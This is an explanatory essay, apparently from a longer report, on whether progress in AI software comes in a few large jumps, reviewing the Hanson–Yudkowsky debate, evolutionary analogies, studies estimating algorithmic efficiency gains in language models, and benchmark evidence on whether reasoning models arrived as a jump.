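Innovation is lumpy if a few large advances account for most of the progress. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about whether innovation in AI will be lumpy. A book on the subject collects their 2008 blog posts, a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate and Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report.

According to *Secret sauce for intelligence*, Hanson thinks most gains are small, and he bases this view on research into innovation in economies and in nature. He also thinks a single team is unlikely to find an idea worth more than everyone else's work combined.

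In the trends AI Impacts studied, robust large jumps made up 1.4% of the new data points but 14% of the progress. Most progress still came from smaller steps, as Hanson expects, but counting innovations would understate how much the rare large ones contribute.

Hanson's second kind of evidence is academic citations. He argues that if a few deep insights drove machine learning, a few papers should collect a larger share of citations than in other fields, but he sees no such difference. Citations are a loose measure of importance, however. Researchers may cite a paper thousands of times because it introduced a convenient tool, and they can't cite an idea that nobody has had yet. An ordinary citation pattern in AI also wouldn't rule out a discovery like fission, since the fields with ordinary patterns may include some that have had one.

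Yudkowsky's case for a few deep insights comes largely from human intelligence. He argues that a fairly short program could learn many different skills, as a brain does, without anyone programming each skill separately. He also cites the scientific method as an organizational insight that suddenly gave people far more control over nature. The example shows that one general method can improve work in many areas, but also that the results can take centuries to accumulate, because people had to build instruments, train scientists and do experiments. Software might spread faster, but a new learning method would still need data and practice.

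Hanson expected the code of a general AI to be complex, with many projects contributing parts and exchanging ideas. During the debate he said it was "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture. Language models are evidence against him on this point. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could write a simple working app although nobody had programmed that skill into it, and Yudkowsky claimed this as support for his own view.

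But a simple design doesn't have to bring a sudden jump, so Yudkowsky and Hanson could both be right: general intelligence could have a simple core without any last insight bringing a leap.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned the game entirely by playing against itself. AlphaZero then used the same general approach for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi.

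These results were encouraging for people who expect a few deep insights to lead to human-level AI. A compact learning method had replaced knowledge that earlier programmers coded by hand, and it worked for more than one game. AI Impacts reports that some people also found it conceivable that a large class of intellectual work requires little beyond the kinds of thinking used in Go. If so, a final software step might already have been close.

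Hanson was not persuaded. In a response quoted in *Secret sauce for intelligence*, he considered whether a few simple tools, in obvious combinations, could do almost every job. The team that found the last such tool might then gain an enormous advantage over everyone else. He didn't think this would happen, but accepted that neither view "can be easily and clearly proven wrong".

The size of the jump these programs made is also unclear. AlphaGo ran on much more hardware than earlier Go programs, so its strength came partly from extra computing power. In a list of research projects quoted in Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, AI Impacts named Go ratings, adjusted for hardware, as a particularly important case to check. Go is not among the 21 areas in AI Impacts' final results.

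AI Impacts considered the claim that AlphaZero was a jump in the ability to play several games with one system. It asked whether anyone had put much effort into that ability before. If few people had, a sudden gain would resemble the *Great Eastern*, an extreme result on a measure that others had neglected. AI Impacts said it would expect more jumps around human-level AI if someone found a substantial jump in an area of AI where people had already been trying hard.

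AlphaZero is good evidence that one learning method can master several similar tasks, but it didn't turn out to supply the missing part of a general intelligence, which limits what it can show about general ability. The program could play millions of games against itself because the rules were exact and every game had a clear result, which isn't true of managing a company or treating a patient.

### From chimpanzees to humans

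The argument from evolution is that a modest biological change may have given humans far greater abilities than chimpanzees, so a modest change to an AI system might have a similar effect. The two species' ancestors separated only a few million years ago, and Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* dates the start of the fourfold growth of the hominid brain to 2.5 million years ago. That is about 100,000 generations at 25 years each, enough time for many small changes but probably not for a complete redesign. Yet humans, unlike chimpanzees, developed language, science and industry.

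In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky also uses human evolution as evidence that improving intelligence doesn't become rapidly harder near human level. His argument assumes that evolution favoured intelligence no more strongly in early humans than in other primates, so that faster progress suggests the improvements were easy. If selection for intelligence became far stronger in early humans, the improvements could have been difficult and still have come quickly.

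Christiano's reply in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) builds on that possibility. Evolution selects for reproduction, and chimpanzees are under little pressure to become better at designing technology. Comparing chimpanzees with humans by their technology therefore makes chimpanzees look much worse than comparing them by the skills chimpanzees need. Once evolution did begin to favour the abilities that support culture, human ancestors may have improved steadily, with the change looking sudden only because so little had happened before. AI developers, however, always select for usefulness. They would try to make something useful out of a system as limited as a chimpanzee, and Christiano expects them to succeed long before AI reaches human level.

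Christiano argues that the fact that intelligence eventually helped humans take over the world doesn't necessarily mean it was good for reproduction. Evolution doesn't select traits for how they will help a species' distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge that benefits the whole group.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, questions whether chimpanzees really missed an easy improvement. He suggests three reasons why they never developed advanced culture, and gives a rough probability that each is the most important:

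- Culture may be of little use until a species has other abilities close to the human level (40%).
- Evolution may have failed to select for culture even though it would have been useful, as Christiano argues (45%).
- The necessary skills may be too complex to evolve quickly (15%).

The first explanation would make a leap more likely even if somebody had selected for culture all along. In Ngo's example, if each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes through about ten people on average before an error. At 95% it passes through about twenty, so a small gain in accuracy doubles how long the skill survives, and the effect gets stronger as errors approach zero. But a critic of Ngo's argument pointed out that skills differ in difficulty. Catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house, so a species might add skills one after another as its accuracy improved,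 without a sudden leap.

Ngo also gives only a 30% chance that AI developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their systems. They might spend years on a less productive approach while computing power accumulates, and then find the better one. This software-limited case requires only that the field has overlooked something important, and doesn't depend on any special feature of evolution. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that even poor optimizers would make fairly continuous progress as long as they kept choosing the more useful systems. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting very fast progress.

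The blog post *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* gives another reason for doubt. If evolution, which moves in small steps, crossed a steep rise in ability, then such a rise must exist somewhere among possible minds. Developers who aim directly at intelligence might be more likely to cross it, since they look for the direction of fastest improvement. The post also questions whether developers do aim at intelligence, because in practice they optimize for narrower measures such as test scores. A commenter replied that if evolution started selecting for intelligence late, the rise may have been smooth, and fast only by evolutionary standards.

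The comparison is also hard to apply to software because human brains grew a great deal as they changed, and nobody can say how much of the difference came from a better design and how much from a larger brain. If most of it came from size, the comparison is about hardware. AI Impacts argues that in that case developers would have no reason to leave the gains from more computing power until the end.

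Humans also owe much of their success to what they learn from one another. AI Impacts raises the possibility that language made groups far more intelligent without making each person vastly better at thinking. A person raised without anyone else's discoveries would invent very little. But language models train on a huge store of human writing, so they already have much of what humans get from culture. They are worse than humans at adding to that store from their own experience. If a new method let many copies of a model learn on the job and share the results, the rise of culture would be a closer comparison.

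Some people draw a different lesson from the same history. They argue that evolution slowly built brains that could learn much faster than evolution itself, so training might likewise produce an AI that improves much faster than training can improve it. Pope rejects this inference in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The argument also concerns what an AI would do after learning to learn quickly, which is closer to an intelligence explosion than to the effect of one last software idea.

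### Variation among humans

Wei Dai's comparison between John von Neumann and other people avoids some of these problems. A much bigger brain can't explain von Neumann's greater ability. Christiano's reply about chimpanzees is also weaker here, because evolution has selected humans for similar skills.

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, explains why variation in human intelligence may be weak evidence about how hard it is to design a better mind. In a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, some can barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. Repairing one might take an afternoon. Somebody who has just built a first car that moves at walking pace is still centuries of engineering away from a rocket car, even though the two cars are equally slow. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation in human intelligence, a less able person resembles the broken rocket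 car and already has most of the good design.

Christiano made a similar point in reply to Dai. If differences between people come from defects, they show how badly a good design can perform, not how easily an engineer could improve it. The differences might instead come from trade-offs between abilities, but the trade-offs in a brain need not exist in a computer. Christiano still accepted the variation as weak evidence for rapid progress.

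Grace thought it would be strange for AI developers to have a good design but only broken versions of it, because they put so much effort into making their best systems work. This can happen on a small scale, as when the ARC-AGI-3 test software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning.

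## Has progress in AI software come in a few large steps?

AI Impacts checked only two AI trends for jumps, so its results are weak evidence about software. Much more data exists on language models, and several research groups have tried to estimate how much each idea contributed to the past decade's progress. If a few ideas account for most of the gain, future breakthroughs may be just as unequal in size, and the last one could be unusually large.

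### A smooth trend with one step in it

The best-known estimate of the total gain comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They took 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and recorded each one's loss on standard collections of text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. They started from a formula that other researchers had fitted to transformers:

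*L* = *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and *D* is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants. Ho, Besiroglu and their colleagues assumed that better software has the same effect as a larger model and more text, and that this effect grows by a constant percentage each year. The best fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The version they published at the NeurIPS conference gives a 90% range of 2 to 22 months.

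The trend compounds to a 22,000-fold saving in compute from 2014 to 2023. This figure is an extrapolation, which Ho and colleagues call naive, and no comparison within the data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. Over the same years, the compute that developers used grew about a millionfold.

A regression that assumes steady improvement can't detect sudden steps, so the researchers added a separate term for the transformer. They estimated that the transformer lowered loss by 4.6%. Loss falls so slowly as compute grows that an older design would have needed 7.2 times as much compute to achieve the same reduction, with an uncertainty range of 3.3 to 45.7 times.

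Because such gains multiply, the usual way to calculate one innovation's share is with logarithms:

share = ln(innovation's gain) ÷ ln(total gain) = ln 7.2 ÷ ln 22,000 ≈ 20%

By this estimate, the transformer was equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary software progress. It was the largest advance estimated separately in the regression, but four-fifths of the gain came from other sources.

Later researchers sometimes attribute a much higher figure, 60-fold, to the same paper. The closest number in the paper is 61-fold, which it cites from an older study of a single translation test.

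### Taking the innovations out again

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments to find the source of the 22,000-fold gain. They built a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

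| Newer component | What it does | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | Determines how units in the network respond to their inputs | 1.17-fold |
| Rotary encoding | Tells the network the order of the words | 1.44-fold |
| Normalization before each layer instead of after it | Keeps signals in the network at a workable size | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW optimizer | Adjusts the parameters during training | 1.67-fold |
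| Newer learning-rate schedules | Change the size of the adjustments as training goes on | Less than 1.05-fold |

Each of these components saved less than half the compute, and together they saved less than their separate results suggest. When the researchers returned four components to their older versions at once, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, rather than the 3.55-fold expected from multiplying the separate savings.

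The same thing happened for the full change from the LSTM to the modern transformer. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one word at a time and was the leading type of language network before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the improvement measured directly was 7.9-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the components of a modern model are suited to one another, so an old component hurts performance more in a modern model than it did in its original one. A large drop in performance when a component is removed from a finished system therefore doesn't show that adding the component caused a large jump when it was new.

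The search had therefore explained very little. Adding other studies' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and the mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network is used for each word, brought the total to only 76-fold, leaving a gap of about 290-fold.

### An advantage that grows with compute

The missing gain could exist only at larger scales. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best results of each design:

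*L* − 1.9 = *A* ÷ *C*^α

*C* is training compute, and 1.9 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α determines how quickly loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer benefits more from each increase in compute.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 above the minimum, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 2.5 above it. According to the fitted curves, a transformer needs roughly 27 times as much compute to get from the first loss to the second, and its advantage over the LSTM somewhat more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

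The other design changes showed no such pattern. A transformer with the four older components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's. The choice of optimizer also made little difference to the exponent.

Gundlach and colleagues identified one other scale-dependent innovation, a change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model. In 2022 a team at DeepMind showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that developers should increase both equally. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much compute this correction saves. The saving grows with the size of the training run: only about 1.1-fold at 10¹⁸ operations, but 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18-fold at 10²⁴.

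They then extended all these results to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023.

| Innovation | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| Moving from LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Dividing compute better between model and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the smaller changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| **Total** | **About 3,360-fold** | **100%** |

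The two scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of the gain. The remaining gap to the 22,000-fold estimate is 6.5-fold.

Past innovations therefore look far less equal than they would be under MTAIR's rule for counting breakthroughs. They are also more unequal than the random cuts considered earlier would usually produce, since the chance that the largest of seven randomly cut pieces covered at least 72% of this gain would be about 0.3%. That comparison depends on counting the transformer as one innovation, although it combined several ideas, and on which smaller changes the researchers chose to include.

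### Did the transformer arrive as a jump?

An innovation can account for most of a field's progress without having caused a jump when it appeared. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute and 352-fold at 2023 levels. The advantage grew a little each year as training runs got larger. In 2023 one could therefore credit the transformer with most of the progress since 2012, even though developers did not get all of that progress at once.

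A 77-fold gain is still large. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so the gain equals about three years of growth in compute. If software was also improving at the rate in the regression, the gain equals less than two years of combined progress in compute and software. Both figures are well below the ten years of progress that AI Impacts calls substantial.

Even the switch to transformers may have been less visible in practice. Ho and colleagues compared an LSTM from 2016 with a transformer from 2018 and attributed 79% of the improvement to the transformer's larger size and only 21% to better software. Their method spreads software progress smoothly over time, so it probably understates a sudden change. It also uses the same scaling exponents for every design, which is why their estimate of the transformer's advantage rises only from 6.6-fold at 10²² operations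 to 7.2-fold at 10²⁵.

A single old step can also make software seem to improve steadily long after the software has stopped changing. Suppose developers train the same type of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, using more compute each time. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, entirely because compute is rising, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold.

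This makes a steady efficiency trend poor evidence that ideas arrive steadily. The trend might come from many small discoveries, or from one large discovery whose value keeps rising. In the second case, improvement could slow sharply if compute stopped growing, and nobody could assume that another discovery of the same size was coming.

Compute also limits discovery, because an idea whose benefit grows with scale can look unimpressive when tested on a small computer. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and validate.

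### How reliable is the extrapolation?

The largest models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight GPUs. Applying the results to 2023 means extending the LSTM's curve by about five orders of magnitude, so a small error in its slope greatly changes the estimate. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. A less cautious way of making the same change gave a range from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold.

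The finding that scale-dependent innovations dominate is more robust than the estimate of the total gain, because they accounted for most of the gain in all of these tests. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory that did most of the research, summarized an earlier version in which the same two innovations supplied 91% of the gain at 2025 compute. The current figure of 88% is for 2023.

However, the comparison may have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years working out how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. With equally careful tuning, the LSTM's curve might be steeper and the transformer's advantage smaller.

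Mixture of experts could change the estimate in the other direction. Gundlach and colleagues gave it a constant twofold gain based on earlier studies. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites newer work in which the gain increases with compute and is sevenfold at 10²² operations in one case and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in another. The sevenfold figure would raise the total to about 11,800-fold, much closer to the regression's 22,000-fold. The transformer and the better division of compute would then account for 77% of the gain, and all three scale-dependent innovations for 97%.

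*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) also classes the transformer and mixture of experts as dependent on compute, but it credits a large part of progress to improvements that aren't. Its examples are rotary encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way of running part of the transformer. FlashAttention saves time and money without reducing the number of operations, so it would count in a ranking of innovations by dollars saved but not in one by operations saved.

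### Better data or better algorithms?

Anson Ho has since questioned what his own regression measured. In an evidence review for Epoch AI, he compared GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If software improves tenfold a year, his best guess, DeepSeek-V3 should use compute about a million times more efficiently. But the two designs don't look different enough to explain such a gap.

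Ho thinks scale-dependence and better training data are each part of the answer. He credits the best argument for data to the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Developers used to train models on raw web text, but now they use heavily processed text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. They also pay large sums for it. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

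Ho noted in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Data can explain this improvement in a way that scale-dependent innovations can't, because innovations that become more valuable only as compute grows would have contributed little during that time.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the two explanations against each other. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The earliest collection was of web pages linked on Reddit, and later ones included a much larger and more carefully filtered sample of the web. They trained small models using combinations of recipe and collection, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

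At 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the oldest data to the newest was worth a 12-fold increase in compute, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was worth only a 3.7-fold increase. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding an effect for the recipe to an effect for the data explains 88% of the variation in scores. But independent compute savings would multiply to 44-fold, and their direct comparison of the oldest recipe and data with the newest gives 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The separate gains overstate the combined one, as in the experiments with LSTMs and transformers.

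This result is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that a change of design mattered most, because the two experiments tested mostly different changes. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on text from the same source, so they couldn't measure gains from better data. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their experiment left out the largest change of design. The two teams roughly agree that improvements to the model's design after 2018 have saved a modest amount of compute.

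The measure of progress matters too. Loss on a fixed body of text shows how well a model predicts that text, and cleaner training data may improve it only slightly. Training on data that resembles the tests raises test scores, so neither measure alone is a good guide to general ability.

Patel and Han also warn that their models were tiny. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits greatly from carefully selected training text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower quality. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but became less useful as compute grew, until not filtering at all worked best. Many design changes prevent large training runs from failing, so they might save almost no compute at 10¹⁹ operations and still be essential at 10²⁵.

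If data does account for much of the gain, this part of progress has probably been gradual, because developers improve their data through many rounds of collecting, filtering and writing. That progress hasn't been perfectly smooth, since one collection, the Pile, did worse in these tests than the older one it followed.

### Byrnes's five kinds of progress

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an algorithm. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, tried to clear this up in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He wrote it quickly and says he has no experience training language models, so his numbers are best treated as informed guesses.

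| Kind of progress | Examples | Byrnes's estimate of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Transformer, optimizers, mixture of experts | A huge gain from the transformer, then probably less than 10-fold since 2018 |
| Longer context windows | Ways to use less memory on long texts | Probably very important, but he has no figure |
| Optimization for particular hardware | FlashAttention, less precise arithmetic | Perhaps 20-fold over a crude first version, with a firm ceiling |
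| Data | Expert-written examples, text from stronger models | Important, but he has no general figure |
| Changes that efficiency doesn't capture well | Training on human ratings, reasoning, use of tools | Not applicable |

Byrnes tested his account on nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might have cut the cost sixfold, better learning algorithms fivefold, optimization 2.5-fold and better data eightfold. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so the exercise shows only that his account is possible.

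Anthropic's Dario Amodei has described much faster progress. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, he wrote that every leading company regularly finds improvements. Many are equivalent to having about 1.2 times as much compute, some to about twice as much, and occasionally one to about ten times as much. He guessed that together they amounted to a roughly fourfold gain a year. At that rate, even a tenfold improvement equals only about 20 months of software progress.

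Byrnes suspects that some of this is double-counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, but only 40% after it buys more chips. Its engineers then get the figure back to 60%. They may count this as a 1.5-fold gain from software, but an outsider would see only more chips, used as efficiently as before.

Readers of Byrnes's post objected that he relied on too short a list of innovations. One reader named more than a dozen from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including Muon, an optimizer that the reader said gave a twofold gain on its own. One of the paper's researchers replied that these fell outside the period they studied, which ended in 2023.

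The same reader pointed to Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021. It matched the scores of two model families from 2023 on a common-sense test using about a tenth of the compute, although its developers had divided that compute in the older, inefficient way. The reader thought the difference showed unexplained progress in algorithms. Byrnes answered that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books. Without an experiment that gives all the models the same text, either could be right.

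Another reader questioned whether data and algorithms can be treated as separate categories. AlphaGo Zero produced its own training data by playing against itself, so the improvement in data came from the algorithm. Likewise, the practice problems that developers now use to train reasoning models would have been useless before somebody invented the training method. In such cases no experiment can determine how much of the improvement came from data and how much from algorithms, because neither has any effect without the other.

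### Near the ceiling of the wrong method

Byrnes cares about this history because it bears on an older dispute. In one view, which he loosely associates with Christiano, machine-learning researchers who pursue an approach soon get close to the best performance that their data and hardware allow. In the other, every approach leaves room for a huge number of improvements that together save orders of magnitude of compute and take thousands of person-years to find. Byrnes thinks language models fit the first view better, because their core algorithm has improved less than tenfold since 2018.

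Byrnes expects human-level AI to come from a different approach, one that needs little compute and doesn't depend on human training data. If researchers quickly get most of what a new approach can offer, a system built on it could go from weak to very strong in a short time. Byrnes admits that the history of language models is not very strong evidence for this.

The LSTM gives his argument some support. In 2017 a design appeared that was perhaps 77 times as efficient. Researchers had carefully tuned the LSTM by then, and someone who looked only at LSTMs might have concluded that better software could add little. When improvements to one approach stop, that approach may be nearly exhausted, but we can't tell from this how much better another could be.

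## Did reasoning models, a recent large software step, arrive as a jump?

The switch from LSTMs to transformers happened before most of today's benchmarks existed. When reasoning models arrived in September 2024, researchers were testing every important model on many benchmarks. Reasoning models are therefore a much better-recorded case of a large software step, and the benchmark results give some idea of whether capability jumped when they came out.

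### What changed in September 2024

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini. OpenAI trained both differently from earlier language models, and both used more computation before answering.

The new stage of training used examples of worked reasoning, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes out its working, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the kind of working that led to correct answers more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because software can check the results.

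The model then uses more computing power on each question, since it may write pages of working before it answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, can run with or without this "extended thinking". Turning it on made the model write 10 to 20 times as much text.

That last figure comes from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which Anson Ho and Arden Berg published in August 2025. They think the early reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary models they were built on. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from a new method and the extra compute needed to run it.

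### How much compute was the idea worth?

To estimate the compute-equivalent gain, Ho and Berg fitted a curve relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their scores on a benchmark. (Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) They used the curve to work out how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1's score, then divided that amount by the compute GPT-4o actually used.

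On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain was about ninefold. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation with two mathematics benchmarks and several other pairs of models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most results fell between 1-fold and 100-fold, with a central estimate of about tenfold. They say this is plausibly larger than the gain from the transformer, at least on these benchmarks. The tenfold estimate is larger than the 7.2-fold gain in Ho's earlier regression, but much smaller than the 77-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for 2017.

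Because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run without extended thinking, Ho and Berg could also separate the effect of training from the effect of longer reasoning. The two contributed about equally. These gains multiply, so a tenfold total would mean a little over threefold from each. Longer reasoning saves only training compute, since the model uses extra compute every time it answers a question.

The estimate is rough. It assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is simply Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed. It also ignores other software improvements, and Ho and Berg think this could make the gain from reasoning look too small.

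A tenfold gain can be converted into years of progress, although Ho and Berg don't do so. Training compute at the frontier grows about fivefold a year, so a tenfold gain equals 1.4 years of that growth. If ordinary software progress also cuts the compute needed threefold a year, the combined rate is 15-fold a year and the gain equals about 0.9 years. With Ho's later guess of tenfold a year for software, it equals 0.6 years. All three figures are far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial jump.

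### An example with the capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a more direct way to measure the step. Epoch AI sets its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A single score means nothing by itself, but a ten-point gain is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 (March 2023), 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 135.2 for o1-preview (September 2024). The calculation below applies AI Impacts' formula to these scores and is not Epoch AI's.

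From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the index rose 4.2 points in 1.27 years, or 3.3 points a year. The reasoning model then added 5.24 points in 0.23 years:

size of jump = 5.24 ÷ 3.31 − 0.23 ≈ 1.4 years

But Epoch AI also fitted a trend to all record-setting models since December 2021, and that trend rose 8.3 points a year before April 2024. At that rate, the same step is a jump of only 0.4 years.

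The two slopes differ so much because the lines start at different points. GPT-4 was about seven points ahead of GPT-3.5, the leading model of a year earlier, and according to Epoch AI it then stayed at the top of the index for roughly a year. A line that begins at GPT-4 includes the year without a new record but leaves out the large gain before it, so almost any later record looks like a jump by comparison.

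The size of the step also depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. AI Impacts compares each new record with the previous one. In Epoch AI's table, the previous record was 132.3, set by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, and measuring from that score makes the step much smaller.

| Earlier trend | Points per year | Jump from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jump from Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
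| Line from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 1.4 years | 0.6 years |
| Non-reasoning models only | 6 | 0.6 years | 0.2 years |
| Epoch AI's trend before April 2024 | 8.3 | 0.4 years | Less than 0.1 years |
| Epoch AI's trend after April 2024 | 15.5 | 0.1 years | None (slightly below trend) |

The last row shows how the step would look to someone already used to the faster pace. It isn't a fair test, because the later trend includes the reasoning models themselves.

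The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI's range for o1-preview is 129.7 to 139.7, so the true gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be anywhere from nothing to almost ten points. The full version of o1, which scored 142.3 in December 2024, could also be counted as the real arrival of reasoning models. Measuring from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the full o1 against the slope of 3.3 points a year gives the largest jump, but even that is only 3.2 years. Measured from Gemini at 8.3 points a year, the full o1 was 0.6 years ahead.

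### A steeper trend afterwards

A trend can also become steeper without any single model being far ahead of the last.

Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend and let the data determine where the bend falls. The slope rose from 8.3 points a year before the bend to 15.5 after it, making the trend 1.85 times as steep, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 3.1 times.

The best estimate for the date of the bend is 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out. The 90% range, from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, also ends before the first reasoning models came out. Perhaps progress sped up for other reasons, and reasoning models then kept up the new pace.

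However, Epoch AI's method could not have detected a jump, because it required the two lines to meet. Suppose the index rose by 8.3 points a year until 12 September 2024, jumped by three points that day, and then rose by 15.5 points a year. If the new line were extended backwards, it would cross the old one in April. The method therefore cannot easily distinguish a bend in April from a small jump in September.

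Either way, the steeper slope soon mattered more than any jump. A difference of about seven points a year matches a three-point jump after about five months and reaches 14 points after two years.

Ho and colleagues ran another check in their Rosetta Stone paper, the basis of the index. They asked what someone extending the trend in a straight line would have predicted at the start of September 2024. They chose that date because it was the worst possible time to make such a forecast. The forecast would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, whereas a leap from far below trend would have made it badly wrong.

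The same paper's test for acceleration also found an acceleration in the real data in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. But when Ho and colleagues ran the test on simulated data with a constant rate of progress, it gave a false alarm 38% of the time, which is a reason for caution about the change of slope. They recommend using the test to flag possible accelerations for further study.

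### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the change in four measures, each of which covers a different mix of skills.

| Measure | What it tracks | Faster progress? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Scores on many benchmarks | Yes |
| METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | The length of task a model can complete half the time | Yes |
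| Combined mathematics index | Scores on several mathematics benchmarks | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Machine-learning programming, with five attempts and no outside tools | No |

METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Its time horizon metric measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest-growing was a single straight line, and the fastest-growing was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a specific date. Others were smooth curves that bend upward, and one used separate straight lines for reasoning models and for the rest. Unlike the lines in the earlier study, these two didn't have to meet.

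A flexible curve can match past data well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the early data, compared the curve's predictions with the scores of later models, then added one more data point and repeated the process. The main measure was the average forecast error over the following six months.

Across the three measures that accelerated, the two separate lines performed best. They showed a one-off jump for reasoning models and a trend about two to three times as steep as that of other models. But on each measure individually, several of the accelerating curves also predicted well, and some rise smoothly with no break. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence that it jumped.

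Other changes also came with reasoning. Epoch AI notes that within a few months developers began to use more computing power for each answer, did more reinforcement learning, and released models that write out their reasoning. These changes overlap, but a model can have one without the others.

WeirdML may have shown no acceleration because developers hadn't trained their models for such restricted conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect. The three measures that did speed up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers had worked hard to improve their models and software can check the answers. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

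METR's figures for individual models don't appear to show a jump at the frontier, though the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. In Epoch AI's copy of the data, o1-preview had a time horizon of 22 minutes, compared with 19 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released three months earlier. In October 2024, less than six weeks after o1-preview, Anthropic released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that reached 30 minutes without being a reasoning model.

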